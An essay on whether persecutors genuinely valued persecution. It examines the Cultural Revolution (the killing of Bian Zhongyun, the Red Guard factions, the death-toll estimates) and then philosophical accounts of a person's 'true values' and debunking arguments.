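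People may still have wanted heretics to suffer after the burnings ended, because anyone who believed in hell, as Konrad did, could leave the punishment to God. If so, they should have asked for harsher courts when belief in hell declined. But as more people in Britain came to doubt hell, Parliament cut the number of capital crimes from more than two hundred to a handful, and there was no serious campaign to punish heretics again. Many other things changed in those years, and some people who wanted heretics to suffer may have kept quiet. But if large numbers had valued the suffering of heretics for its own sake, independently of what they believed about God and the soul, we would expect more of them to have demanded it after they lost their faith in hell.

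## The Cultural Revolution

Belief in hell faded over generations, but many people who joined the Cultural Revolution were still young when the Communist Party condemned it. Researchers could ask them what they had wanted. Some of the first interviews took place in Hong Kong in the 1970s, with people who had left China. These emigrants had little reason to defend Mao and may have wanted to sound less zealous than they had been, so we also need to look at what people wrote and did at the time.

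### Schools that rewarded political virtue

*Competitive Comrades* (Shirk 2023, first published in 1982) studies Chinese high schools between 1960 and 1966. Shirk calls the system they belonged to a "virtuocracy" because it gave the best opportunities to people who showed political virtue. A school can't test devotion to Mao with an exam, as it can mathematics, so it can only reward pupils who look devoted. This gives every pupil a reason to suspect that the others are acting.

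Unger, in *Turmoil at the Grassroots in China's Cultural Revolution*, explains why pupils competed to look devoted. Universities considered a student's exam marks, inherited class label and political activism, and they judged activism by membership in the Communist Youth League. Pupils could not change their labels, and because the exam was nationwide, they lost little by helping one another prepare for it. But each classroom had only a few League places a year, and by the last years of school the existing members largely decided who got them. So pupils flattered the members and tried to look more devoted than everyone else. Some filled diaries with revolutionary feeling and left them open for others to see.

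Unger's interviewees said that such tricks, including their own, had embarrassed them, and that many of them had longed to prove their devotion in some grand way. Pupils who wanted only a university place would have had no reason to be embarrassed by a trick that worked. If the interviewees remembered their feelings correctly, they wanted to be real revolutionaries and disliked having to pretend. By 1966, many ambitious pupils were looking for a way to prove their devotion that was harder to fake than a diary.

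Class labels made the competition bitter. When pupils from educated families displayed their devotion, "red" classmates scoffed that such people had no reason to be grateful to the party. In the mid-1960s the authorities gave red pupils more priority for places in the Communist Youth League, then in 1965 improved everyone else's chances again, so each side had recently seen the rules change against it.

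### How students came to kill their deputy head

Bian Zhongyun had been a party member for 25 years and helped run a girls' school about a kilometre from Tiananmen Square. Half of its pupils were daughters or other relatives of senior officials. Wang's *Bian Zhongyun* describes the two months that led to her death.

On 1 June 1966, national radio broadcast a poster from Peking University that attacked the university's leaders and called for eradicating enemies of the state. By noon the next day, three students led by Song Binbin, a general's daughter, had put up a similar poster at the girls' school. They pledged their lives to Mao and attacked the school's administrators. The party had already called for criticism of educators, so the students could expect approval. They got it on 3 June, when the Youth League sent a work team of officials, who took over the school and backed the students.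 The team set up a committee with a representative from each class, and all but one were daughters of the most senior officials.

The students then had to find crimes for Bian to have committed. Their posters accused her of joining the city's former party leaders in a plot, which no schoolgirl could have known about. They said she opposed the party's class policy because the school had rejected the daughter of China's president, Liu Shaoqi, for scoring two points too low on an exam. They also said she opposed Mao. After an earthquake near Beijing, a pupil had asked whether anyone should rescue his portraits if another one struck, and Bian had told the pupils only to get out of the building quickly. A sincere believer might have been shocked by that answer. It is harder to see how anyone could have honestly believed she was plotting a coup, but nobody at the school publicly questioned the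 charge.

On 23 June the whole school had to attend a struggle session. Students kicked Bian and hit her with wooden training rifles, and when she fell, others poured cold water on her and pulled her up by the hair. Afterwards she wrote to party officials, admitting to errors she had not made, declaring her support for the Cultural Revolution and asking them not to allow violence against her, but nobody answered. Her letter is the clearest example of preference falsification in the episode, although a party member of her standing may have meant some of what she wrote.

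At the end of July, Mao ordered the work teams to leave the schools, so the school's new Red Guards could now hold struggle sessions without permission and use violence. On 1 August, Mao wrote to Red Guards at another Beijing school to say that he supported them, according to The China Project's *Mao's Cultural Revolution turns deadly* (2023). On 4 August, Red Guards at Bian's school tied up ten classmates from "bad" families and made them say that they deserved to die. Early the next morning, another deputy head, Hu Zhitao, told a city official that people at the school were in danger of being killed. He told her to go back. That afternoon, students made Bian and two other administrators kneel, and for three hours hit them with nail-spiked clubs and scalded them with boiling water. When Bian lost consciousness, they put her in a garbage cart, and she was dead by the time she was examined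 at a hospital. She was the first educator whom Red Guards murdered, according to Yu (2025), in *Though I Am Gone, Judgment Has Not Arrived*.

Obedience explains much of this. The students attacked the people the party had told them to attack, and killed someone only after Mao had removed the officials who might have stopped them. But nobody is known to have ordered them to kill Bian, and Mao's approval doesn't explain the boiling water. Some students may have been cruel or hated her. Others may have been trying to outdo one another, because students who had been hitting administrators since June would have had to do something worse to stand out. Everyone had also just seen what happened to the ten classmates, so they had good reason to be afraid to object.

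The writer Jung Chang, quoted in ChinaFile's *How Reds Smashed Reds*, describes how these motives could combine. When some students held back from attacking teachers, a seventeen-year-old told them that Mao considered mercy to the enemy cruel to the people, and that anyone afraid of blood should not be a Red Guard. The others were revolted by what he was doing but fell silent, because they had learned to be ruthless to class enemies and could not argue with him. Chang was afraid to object, but she also says she was keen to be a Red Guard and that people could be devoted to Mao without being violent. Her silence about the beatings supports the pretence view, while her sincere admiration for Mao, in whose name her classmates carried them out, supports the other two views.

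On the night of the murder, two students told Bian's husband to say only that she had died of high blood pressure, according to China Unofficial Archives. The cover story suggests that the students did not expect everyone to admire the killing. Any doubts they had about how others would react did not last. On 18 August Song Binbin pinned a Red Guard armband on Mao at Tiananmen. Red Guards and others killed nearly 1,800 people in Beijing in August and September, according to *Song Binbin dies at 77*.

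### Which side students took

The first Red Guards mostly came from red families and kept other students out of their groups. That autumn, Mao decided they were wasting time on powerless teachers and told people to attack party leaders who supposedly wanted capitalism. Many of those leaders were the first Red Guards' parents. Students from educated families were delighted and formed their own Red Guard groups. In the southern city of Guangzhou, the Rebels attacked local party leaders and the Loyalists defended them.

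In *Students and Class Warfare*, Chan, Rosen and Unger (1980) attributed these factions to the earlier conflict over class labels. They asked 74 former high school students from Guangzhou what each classmate had done, gathering information on about 2,200 people. Unger reports that 73 per cent of officials' children had joined the Loyalists and 61 per cent of students from educated middle-ranking families had joined the Rebels. The children of red industrial workers split more evenly, with 40 per cent Loyalists and 34 per cent Rebels.

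This is useful evidence because Mao had changed the target and both sides still professed loyalty to him. If officials' children had simply been obeying Mao, they would have turned on party leaders when he told them to. Instead, most defended the people their own rank depended on. They may also have been sincere, since a girl who knew her father well had some reason to doubt that he was a traitor. But far fewer students had asked whether the teachers they attacked in August were innocent.

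The survey also shows that many people stayed out of the fighting. Only 8 per cent of officials' children stayed at home, compared with about half of the students from less educated middle-ranking families and most students from bad families. Students with good labels knew their labels would help protect them if their side lost. So fear often kept people out of the factions. But it gave pupils a reason to attend struggle sessions, because anyone who stayed away risked becoming the next target.

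Andrew Walder, a sociologist who once accepted this explanation of the factions, came to think that it did not fit Beijing's universities. His *Ambiguity and Choice in Political Movements* (2006) reconstructs the events of June and July 1966 at 22 universities with 71 per cent of the city's university students. If students had followed their interests, those with party ties should have defended their university's leaders, with the work team's help. But work teams protected the leaders throughout at only two of the universities, and ended up destroying the leadership at 13. The team at Peking University, for example, judged fewer than 8 per cent of 694 officials to be fully reliable. Students there could not save the leaders even if they wanted to, so they argued about whether to obey the work team.

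Students from similar families came to opposite conclusions. The team at the Beijing Aeronautics Institute branded more than 200 of its opponents enemies of the party, and 90 per cent of them reportedly came from red families. At some universities, a team that had defended the leaders left and a second team arrived to purge those leaders. Most of the first team's active supporters backed the second just as enthusiastically. They can hardly have judged the evidence against the leaders carefully both times. They may have wanted to be on the winning side, or they may have sincerely trusted the party to know who its enemies were. Either way, their accusations are poor evidence of what they thought of the accused.

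When the teams left, their accusations stayed in their opponents' files and could ruin their careers. The opponents therefore tried to take power from the students who had cooperated with the teams, but those students refused to give it up. Walder (2010), in *Fractured Rebellion*, says that students were trapped in a fight that lasted almost two years because losing was so dangerous. Those who lost could end up in prison or a labour camp. He told Rorotoko that each side thought it was doing what Mao wanted. On this account, students who had first spoken up to show their loyalty kept fighting mainly because they feared what would happen if they stopped.

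The two explanations are mostly about different people, so they conflict less than they seem to. High school students in Guangzhou were competing for university places, while university students in Beijing had already won theirs, and national leaders were interfering in their disputes. Unger accepts Walder's account of Beijing, and Walder regards the Guangzhou survey as the best evidence for the opposing view.

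Neither explanation shows that the students' ideals were fake. The Rebels Unger describes came to believe in what they called "big democracy", a right to criticise local leaders and help decide local policy. They thought this belief distinguished them from the Loyalists, who favoured control from above. Many had become Rebels for other reasons and developed the ideal while attacking party leaders, which matches the formation view's account of how people acquire values.

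### Acting out a revolution

The sociologist Guobin Yang gives more weight to students' beliefs than to ambition and fear, which do not easily explain why they would risk death for a faction. According to ChinaFile's *The Red Guard Generation and Political Activism in China*, he argues that young people were enacting an imaginary revolution between 1966 and 1968. They had been born too late to fight in the revolution that brought the party to power in 1949, but had grown up admiring the people who did. Yang told Omnia that as children they had been very proud of the new socialist nation.

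Dawn quotes Yang as saying that the young rebels often imitated roles in the "sacred script" of the Chinese revolution. For example, a student in Chongqing wrote in a letter that his mother had to beg for food before 1949. Yang says that performance and reality were one. The performance need not have been pretence, since someone who copies a hero because he wants to be like him is not lying about his values.

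This helps to explain why students saw enemies in such unlikely places. A revolutionary hero needs counter-revolutionaries to fight, and in a school the most obvious candidates were the teachers. Yang also argues that the revolutionary myths encouraged people to prove their credentials through violence. His explanation therefore includes both belief and competition, since students cared about who was the revolution's best fighter because they believed in the revolution.

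Letters and newsletters are weaker evidence for this than they seem. Unger found that Red Guards kept their personal grievances out of their newsletters because nobody was supposed to have any. An ambitious student and a devoted one would both have written about their love for Mao. Many of the fighters in Chongqing were also workers in arms factories, whose reasons for fighting may have had little to do with stories they had heard at school. Since both factions imitated the same heroes, those heroes cannot explain why a student joined one side rather than the other.

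### How many people died, and who killed them

Nobody counted the dead at the time. *Rebellion and Repression in China, 1966–1971* (Walder, 2014) bases its estimate on local histories from 2,213 cities and counties, most published in the late 1980s and the 1990s. Walder's researchers recorded deaths only where a history gave a number, so a passage saying that many people had died counted as zero. The total, including some unpublished figures, was about 274,000.

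The true number must be much higher, because the local histories leave out many deaths. Walder checked this in 103 places for which he had other records, mainly secret party investigations. In the Guangxi region, the published histories included 63 per cent of the deaths in the investigators' reports. In 17 places elsewhere, they included only 16 per cent of the deaths in unpublished records. The death rate in those records was 2.1 per 1,000 inhabitants, which would mean about 1.5 million deaths in a country of 731 million. Guangxi's rate of 3.3 per 1,000 would mean 2.4 million, but Walder treats this as an upper limit because few other regions were as violent.

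He also used statistical models to allow for histories that gave little detail, and arrived at 1.1 to 1.6 million deaths. He later learned of two internal party inquiries, which had put the number at 1.2 million in 1982 and 1.7 million in 1987. In Stanford News' *China's Cultural Revolution was a power grab from within the government* (2019), an interview about his book *Agents of Disorder*, he says the true figure is probably close to 1.6 million. *The Cultural Revolution in the Countryside* (Walder and Su, 2003) had estimated 750,000 to 1.5 million deaths in rural areas alone.

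The local histories link 176,226 deaths to particular events, so they also give some idea of who was responsible.

| Cause | Deaths | Share |
|---|---|---|
| "Cleansing the Class Ranks", an official campaign of 1968–69 | 96,109 | 55% |
| Other actions by the authorities | 34,269 | 19% |
| Battles between rebel factions | 30,937 | 18% |
| Other actions by rebels | 6,109 | 3% |
| Unclear who was responsible | 8,802 | 5% |

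Rebels, including the Red Guards, caused only about a fifth of these deaths, and most of the people they killed were other rebels. Deaths like Bian's were a small part of the total. The histories may have missed many such deaths, but official accounts emphasise the chaos the rebels caused, so their compilers had no obvious reason to hide killings by rebels in particular.

Most of the victims died after the army had restored order. In the largest campaign, officials and soldiers investigated people for their class origins, past politics or links with foreigners. Some of the accused died during interrogation or killed themselves, and others were executed after political trials. Interrogators had orders to follow and careers to protect, much like the clerics in Moore's account of medieval persecution. Teenagers competing to show their virtue can explain only a small share of these deaths.

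Walder also argues in *Agents of Disorder* that local governments fell in early 1967 largely because their own officials formed rebel groups and overthrew their superiors. Students and workers rebelled widely only later. Like everyone else, these officials declared that they were defending Mao's revolution, and some took their superiors' jobs. They had an obvious reason to believe what they said, or at least to say it, though that doesn't prove they were insincere.

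### Neighbours who killed neighbours

In the autumn of 1967, militiamen in the village of Xiaojiang in Hunan arrested a tractor driver named Sha Kaichu. He had fought for China in the Korean War, but his father had been a landlord. Su describes in *Collective Killings in Rural China during the Cultural Revolution* how Sha's next-door neighbour, Zheng Mengxu, beat him to death with a club and came home shouting, "This is great!" Zheng then stood in the neighbourhood with a rifle round his neck and announced the deaths of Sha and five other descendants of landlords.

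According to the sociologist Yang Su, ordinary villagers carried out such killings in the name of their community while other villagers looked on. He calls these places "willing communities". He thinks the killers had considerable freedom from the state and were not simply carrying out a central policy of extermination. In his account of Guangxi in 1968, the authorities accused a rebel faction of conspiring with class enemies. Villagers who had never met a rebel then attacked neighbours whose families had been labelled class enemies.

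Walder (2021) disagrees, using party investigations from the 1980s to argue in *Anatomy of a Regional Civil War* that the village militias who did the killing were helping to suppress rebels across the province. In *Civil War in Guangxi*, he also objects that families with bad labels lived all over China, but mass killings of them were rare outside Guangxi. If villagers' hatred of these families was much the same everywhere, it can't explain why so many more of them died in Guangxi.

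Walder's objection is strong, but it concerns the number of killings, not what the killers felt. Zheng's village leader and the militia had decided on the killings together, so Zheng may have been following orders, but he did not have to celebrate. He may have hated the family, or wanted the other villagers to see how loyal he was. The state had also given him the house it confiscated from Sha's father, so he had a personal interest in believing that landlords deserved whatever happened to them.

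The onlookers' silence is even harder to interpret, because the killers were armed and anyone who objected could have been killed too. In two of the villages Unger studied, people who attended mass struggle meetings in a nearby town earned work points, which determined their share of the collective's income. An observer at one of these meetings could not have told whether people had come out of hatred or for the points.

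### A son who denounced his mother

In 1970 Zhang Hongbing, aged 15 or 16, heard his mother, Fang Zhongmou, criticise Mao at home. She also burned a picture of Mao. *China's Cultural Revolution* (Branigan, 2013) reports that Zhang and his father denounced her. Zhang wrote to his fellow Red Guards that she should be executed, according to South China Morning Post's *Former Red Guard regrets causing mother’s death during Cultural Revolution*. A firing squad shot her that April.

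The pretence view doesn't easily explain this case. Fang had spoken to her own family, so Zhang could have kept quiet without losing anyone's admiration. He might have feared that someone would find out and punish the whole family for hiding a counter-revolutionary, and he might also have hoped for praise. But he only had to report her to protect himself, and he went further by asking for her death. Zhang says that in his eyes she was "no longer my mother, but an enemy", which sounds like real conviction.

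He has since said that he will never forgive himself and that he broke the Chinese code of family relations. In an interview quoted by Capital FM's *Aging Chinese apologise for Cultural Revolution evil* (2013), he said that the times had "formatted" any kindness in him, as if someone had wiped a computer disk. This fits the formation view, but it also lets him put some of the blame on the people who raised him. His regret shows that he no longer holds the values he acted on in 1970, though he may have held them then.

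### People who refused to go along

Yu Luoke was a factory apprentice in Beijing whose parents had bad class labels. In an essay that a student newspaper printed in January 1967, he argued that society shapes young people more than their families do, and that the state should judge them by their own conduct. Unger says Rebel Red Guards read it very widely. Many of them came from families that the class labels had held back, so they had probably disliked the doctrine long before anyone attacked it in print. The authorities arrested Yu in 1968 and executed him in 1970, when he was 27. Like many of his readers, he stood to gain if his argument won, but the danger he faced makes it unlikely that he wrote the essay to get ahead.

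ChinaFile's *Zhang Zhixin* describes a party member who had less to gain. She criticised Mao's deputy, Lin Biao, and Mao's wife, Jiang Qing, and the authorities arrested her in 1969. She would probably have served a few years in a labour camp if she had admitted her errors, but she refused. In prison she wrote down her thoughts on toilet paper, and the authorities executed her in 1975. She said that whatever happened, she would remember that she was a Communist Party member. So people could believe in communism without approving of the persecution, just as Castellio believed in hell without approving of burning Servetus.

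There were probably few people like her, but we cannot tell how many others agreed with her in private. Most of the distillery workers Unger interviewed in Chengdu recalled just trying to get through each day, and the women remembered being baffled and worried about their children. He found none of these feelings in the newsletters. The written record comes mainly from people who were active, so it makes the public look more fanatical than it was.

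### Apologies half a century later

In January 2014 Song Binbin returned to her old school, bowed before a bust of Bian Zhongyun and apologised for failing to protect her. Song denied taking part in the beating and did not say who had murdered Bian. Nobody has ever faced criminal charges for the murder. Bian's widower, Wang Jingyao, rejected the apology. The scholar Margaret Hillenbrand told China Digital Times that the apology, though incomplete, had "cracked the ice" of the silence about the Red Guards.

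Apologies can be preference falsification too. Song may have been sincere, but she also had a reputation to repair, because people had connected her name with the murder for decades.

Many former Red Guards never apologised, which is also hard to interpret. If most of them had hated the violence at the time, we might expect more to have said so later, though speaking out was still not entirely safe. The party discourages discussion of the period, and anyone who confessed might expose old friends or face victims' families. Some may have said nothing because they were ashamed, and others because they had only watched and did not think they had anything to apologise for.

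### Why it stopped

The campaigns ended quickly after Mao died in 1976. In 1979 the party removed the labels from most former landlords and rich peasants, and no large movement arose to restore them. This is what we would expect if people had been pretending all along and no longer had to.

But most of the killing had stopped years earlier. The students' battles ended in 1968, and the deadliest official campaigns were over by the end of 1970. The events of 1976 are therefore weak evidence of why students had beaten their teachers ten years before. They mainly show that the persecution depended on people at the top. Officials had chosen the targets, called the meetings and run the prisons, so the meetings stopped when new leaders gave different orders, whether or not the people who attended had changed their minds.

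Many people had changed their minds by then. In April 1976, while Mao was still alive, thousands gathered in Tiananmen Square to mourn the premier, Zhou Enlai, and to protest against government policies. They risked arrest, so they were not just following new orders. Some may have hidden their doubts since 1966, but sincere believers had also had plenty of reasons to become disillusioned. Students in the countryside had seen how poor the peasants still were. In 1971 Lin Biao, whom the party had named as Mao's successor, died in a plane crash while fleeing to the Soviet Union, and the government then told people that he had been a traitor. Others may have kept their ideals but grown tired of meetings and confessions.

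A rapid end to the attacks does not count against the sincerity view either. After 1976 the party stopped rewarding attacks on class enemies and also declared many of the accused innocent, so people who had wanted praise and people who had wanted to defend the revolution lost their reasons for attacking at the same time. Anyone who, like Konrad, simply thought the victims deserved to suffer still had a reason to go on, but would have been wise to keep quiet after 1979.

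Some participants still valued the freedom to speak that they had felt in those years. A retired distillery worker told Unger that before the Cultural Revolution, workers could say nothing when their bosses gave orders, and he remembered his relief at being able to say anything. Former Rebel Red Guards often described the same sense of release. None of the memories Unger quotes are of enjoying other people's suffering, although anyone who had enjoyed it would probably not have told him.

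## What makes a value a person's true value

A former Red Guard who remembered everything and hid nothing might still be unable to say what she truly valued in 1966. She could report that she hated her teacher, wanted her classmates' admiration and felt sick after the beating. But to say which of these feelings showed her true values, she would need to know what a true value is, and philosophers have given several answers.

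These answers are easiest to compare for an imaginary person, because we can describe his mind completely. Ulrich, for example, is an inquisitor who has burned twelve heretics and risen from friar to the archbishop's chief judge. He believes that the burnings keep other people out of hell and that heretics deserve to burn. He enjoys his rank but is ashamed of enjoying it. He pities the people he condemns, but he thinks pity is a weakness and prays to be rid of it.

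### The values that make sense of what he does

Vanessa Kosoy, who thinks genes largely determine people's values, defines a person's true values as the ones by which the person "seems most like a rational agent". To apply this to Ulrich, we ask which aims would make his choices most sensible, given his beliefs.

Suppose Ulrich has had to choose 20 times between a heresy case in the city, where the archbishop will hear about it, and one in a mountain village. In 12 of these choices, the heretic in the city was also leading more people astray, and Ulrich took the city case. In the other eight, Ulrich knew that the heretic in the mountains was doing more harm, but he went there once and stayed in the city seven times. A wish to save souls explains 13 of his 20 choices, and a wish for rank explains 19. On Kosoy's definition, he apparently values rank more than saving souls, even if he believes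 otherwise.

The definition can expose self-deception because it does not rely on what people say about themselves. But historians rarely know what an inquisitor believed. If Ulrich had thought that heresy spreads faster in cities, the same seven choices would have made sense for a man who cared only about souls. The definition also leaves open how many aims to allow. A strong wish for rank and a weaker concern for souls together explain all 20 choices, but with enough aims we could explain any behaviour perfectly. Kosoy thinks the idea can arguably be made mathematically precise, but anyone who does so has to decide how to weigh the simplicity of a set of values against how closely it fits a person's choices.

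### The desires he wants to have

In "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt pointed out that people have desires about their own desires. He described two drug addicts with the same craving. One hates it and doesn't want it to move him, while the other is happy to have it. Frankfurt thinks that when the unwilling addict takes the drug, the craving moves him against his will. Frankfurt was writing about free will, but his idea also suggests that a person's true values are the desires he wants to act on.

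Ulrich regards his ambition as the unwilling addict regards his craving. He wants to be guided by his anger at heretics, not by ambition or pity. On this account, he truly values punishing heretics and does not truly value his rank, which is nearly the opposite of what his conduct suggested.

Ulrich's pity does not count as a true value either. A well-known case from fiction suggests that this conclusion is wrong. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn helps his friend Jim escape from slavery, although he has grown up believing that this is theft and expects to go to hell for it. He does not endorse his sympathy for Jim, but many readers think it shows what he cares about better than his conscience does.

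Joe Carlsmith, the philosopher whose imaginary "ghost" Wei Dai quoted, asks why a desire about desires should have more authority than any other. If a woman wants her colleague to suffer but wishes she didn't, her two desires conflict, and calling one higher does not explain why it should win. The problem is worse if, as Steven Byrnes's work suggests, people endorse roughly the desires that would impress their friends and idols. Treating endorsed desires as true values would then give the most authority to the desires that status has influenced most. Ulrich, for example, may be ashamed of his ambition because his fellow friars admire humility.

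### What he would want if he knew everything

Other philosophers look to what a person would want with full information. In "Moral Realism" (1986), Peter Railton describes Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk. Lonnie doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him feel worse. If he knew, he would want his actual self to drink clear fluids. Railton concludes that what is good for a person is what a fully informed and rational version of him would want his actual self to want. Railton uses this idea to define a person's good, but we can also use it to define true values.

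David Lewis's "Dispositional Theories of Value" (1989) adds an information requirement to Frankfurt's idea. For Lewis, to value something is to want to want it, and something is a value if we would be disposed to value it after imagining it as fully as possible. Ulrich would have to imagine what the fire is like for the woman in it and what her death is like for her children, and then see whether he still wanted to want her burned.

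If there is no hell, a fully informed Ulrich loses Martin's reason for burning heretics, which was to protect other people. If there is a hell and the burnings keep people out of it, he may continue. He wants to protect people in both cases, so thus far only his means depend on which is true. This makes it less odd than it may seem that we have to settle a question of theology to find out whether he truly wants the burnings.

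Ulrich's belief that heretics deserve to burn, which he shares with Konrad, is harder to assess. Imagining the woman's pain might make him give it up. But he has watched twelve people burn, so he may already know a great deal about the pain and approve of it.

### When different ways of reflecting give different answers

Carlsmith was once inclined to think that people should value whatever an idealised version of themselves would value. He came to doubt that this gives a single answer, partly because the order in which people learn things may affect what they end up valuing.

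What Ulrich ends up wanting may depend on the order in which he learns the same facts. If he lives for a year with the families of people he burned and then reads the theologians, he may see the theologians' arguments as excuses. If he reads the theologians first, he may see the families' grief as sad but necessary for justice. To say which values are truly his, we would need to know which order is better.

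We might look for a best way of reflecting that does not depend on anyone's attitudes. It seems natural to require full information, but that would not settle how Ulrich should weigh his pity against his anger. If we also require him to reflect calmly and with empathy, we have already favoured some values over others. Carlsmith asks why the judgments we make when calm should count for more than those we make when we feel strong emotion.

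We might instead let Ulrich choose how to reflect. He would probably choose to pray, consult his confessor and avoid heretical books, and his views would change little. Most people would say he had chosen badly, but this approach has no standard beyond his own choice by which to judge it.

We can't settle how a person should reflect by appealing to what his idealised self would recommend, because we don't yet know which self that is. The person's approval of the method afterwards isn't enough either, because a man brainwashed into loving cruelty may be grateful to the people who brainwashed him.

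Full information also requires an extraordinary mind. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with patterns of light for reasons no human could follow. He is unsure whether to trust this being or regard it as an alien that happens to have started out as him. A version of Ulrich who knew everything might be just as strange to Ulrich.

These problems matter less if different methods of reflection mostly agree. Suppose we could run 100 reasonable versions of Ulrich's reflection, and he rejected the burnings in 95 of them. Even if the versions disagreed about everything else, we could say the burnings were a mistake by his own standards. We couldn't say that if they split 50 to 50. Nobody knows how such reflections would turn out for a real inquisitor, so Dai's guess that the morality of eternal torture is an error is partly a guess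 about their outcome.

### The view that no fact settles it

Carlsmith tentatively concludes that a person's true values are not always there to discover. Ulrich has ambition, anger, pity and concern for souls, and perhaps nothing about him determines which should take priority. He can find out what he would want after various kinds of reflection, but he still has to decide how much weight to give each result. In deciding, he partly makes himself into someone who values one thing more than another.

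On this view, Ulrich can still be wrong about hell, about what the burnings achieve, or about why he stays in the city. But once he has corrected these mistakes, there may be no further fact about whether the real Ulrich is the angry one or the merciful one.

| Account | Punishing heretics because they deserve it | His own rank | Mercy |
|---|---|---|---|
| What makes sense of his conduct | Perhaps, but less than rank | Yes | No sign of it, since he spares nobody |
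| What he wants to want | Yes | No | No |
| What he would want with full information | Depends on how he reflects | Probably, unless he comes to despise it | Depends on how he reflects |
| No fact settles it | No answer until he decides | No answer until he decides | No answer until he decides |

So the claim that persecutors did not really value persecution may be true on one account and false on another, even if everyone agrees on what the persecutors thought and did. Dai's remark that many people are unwilling to reflect suggests he has the full-information account in mind.

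### People find the true self where they see goodness

Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) described people whose behaviour had changed and asked participants whether each change came from the person's true self. Participants were more likely to say yes when they thought the change was for the better.

The first two of these studies had only 130 and 201 participants, so Lee and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, repeated them with 803 Americans. For each change in a person, participants could attribute it to the true self, to a "surface self" learned from society, or to neither. They chose the true self for 68 per cent of the good changes, 54 per cent of the bad ones and 37 per cent of neutral ones, such as coming to prefer a different kind of computer. For example, 65 per cent chose it when someone overcame alcoholism, compared with 35 per cent when someone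 became an alcoholic. The pattern reversed in a story about a boss, where 59 per cent chose the true self for the change for the worse and 44 per cent for the change for the better.

Other stories divided people by their politics. Participants rated from 1 to 9 how much a change was due to the person's true self emerging.

| Direction of the change | Liberal participants | Conservative participants |
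|---|---|---|
| Liberal, such as a sexist person coming to believe in equality | 6.1 | 5.6 |
| Conservative, such as an atheist becoming religious | 4.9 | 6.6 |

Liberals and conservatives read the same stories, so the difference must come from the participants. Similarly, a reader who values pity may for that reason be sure that the real Ulrich is the one who pities his victims. Another inquisitor would probably see Ulrich's zeal as his true self and dismiss the pity as something Ulrich had picked up from soft-hearted relatives.

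The bias is only partial, since participants still attributed more than half of the bad changes to the true self. Some found the sudden changes in the stories confusing. All were Americans answering online, but Lee and Feldman cite other research that found the same tendency across ages and cultures. Participants also rated their own true selves 83 out of 100 for goodness, and the average person's 72.

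These results describe how people judge, but don't show whether their judgements are correct. Someone who tends to see goodness in everyone could still be right about Ulrich, but she should not count her strong impression as much evidence. The same may also apply to philosophers. Neither Railton nor Lewis says that a person's true values must be good. But anyone who applies their accounts has to decide whether Ulrich should spend his time imagining the woman's pain or the insult to God, and a philosopher who chooses the pain may be finding the values she hoped to find.

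### From "caused by status" to "not truly valued"

Suppose we could prove that Ulrich believes heretics deserve to burn only because this belief won him promotion. That alone wouldn't show that he doesn't really value their punishment, though many people would think it did.

Some writers have suggested that Karl Marx developed his views on alienation, the estrangement of workers from their work and from themselves, because he had a painful skin disease that causes self-loathing. Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, says it would be absurd to reject Marx's claims for this reason. Critics have to find flaws in his arguments. Rejecting a claim merely because of where it came from is called the genetic fallacy.

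Still, origins sometimes matter. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, adapt an example from the philosopher Richard Joyce in which you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discover that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. You should stop relying on your belief, because the pill would have produced it whether or not it was true. But you should not conclude that the belief is false, and one species of baobab does grow wild in Australia.

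Philosophers call an argument of this kind a debunking argument. In the form that Kahane sets out, the argument against Ulrich would be:

1. Ulrich believes that heretics deserve to burn because the belief earned him rank.
2. What earns a person rank has no connection with what other people deserve.
3. Ulrich is therefore not justified in believing that heretics deserve to burn.

The first premise depends heavily on what "because" means. If Einstein had been a better musician, he might never have taken up physics or come to believe in relativity, but this is no reason to doubt relativity. Similarly, ambition may only have brought Ulrich to a university, where Aquinas's comparison of heretics with forgers persuaded him. We would then have to examine the comparison itself. The debunking argument works best if Ulrich has no argument and simply finds it obvious that heretics deserve to burn.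 Kahane notes that we can't give further reasons for many of our basic moral beliefs either.

Even a successful debunking argument shows only that Ulrich's belief is unjustified. He may still hold it and care about it, since people can be devoted to things they have no good reason to believe. To conclude that he doesn't truly value the punishment, we need another premise, such as that a true value is one a person would keep after learning where it came from. The same history could then lead to opposite verdicts, depending on how Ulrich responded to it. He might be horrified to discover that he had burned twelve people for the sake of a title, or he might thank God for using his ambition to lead him to the truth.

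Kahane points out that debunking arguments also assume that there are objective moral truths. A process can fail to track the truth about what heretics deserve only if there is such a truth. If moral claims merely express what people want or approve of, Ulrich's ambition may have given him his values much as a mother's kindness gives her children theirs, and there is no moral truth that either process failed to track.

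The philosopher Sharon Street uses this point against moral realism, the view that moral truths exist independently of anyone's attitudes. Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, starts from the claim that evolution has greatly influenced what people value. A realist could say that evolution had nothing to do with the moral truths, but then it would be an extraordinary coincidence if evolution had led us to them. Or a realist could say that our ancestors survived better because they grasped moral truths, but a simpler explanation is that people who cared for their children left more descendants, whether or not caring for children is objectively good. Street concludes that antirealists are better off, because they can accept that values have many causes that have nothing to do with reason.

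If Street is right, we can't dismiss Ulrich's values just by showing that status produced them. Dai's word "error" would have to mean that Ulrich has failed by his own standards, and showing that requires evidence about what he would think after reflecting. If moral realism is true, "error" can also mean that Ulrich is wrong to think heretics deserve to burn. But he could be wrong about morality and still truly value their punishment.

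### Compassion earns status too

Ulrich's sister Agnes nurses lepers. The town admires her for it, her convent has made her abbess, and she believes that nuns who care for the sick go to heaven. If we could prove that she came to value compassion because it earned her rank, we could make the debunking argument against her compassion with only a few words changed.

The experiments suggest that Agnes has even more to gain than Ulrich, since sharing money won far more trust than punishing selfish people. Storr's evidence about organ donors also concerns generosity rather than cruelty. So if we discard Ulrich's values because they won him status, it seems we have to discard Agnes's too.

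Kahane describes the same problem for arguments about evolution. Philosophers often use these arguments against particular beliefs they already reject, but evolution has influenced nearly all of our values. He concludes that if the arguments work at all, they will change our moral outlook far more radically than the people who use them intend.

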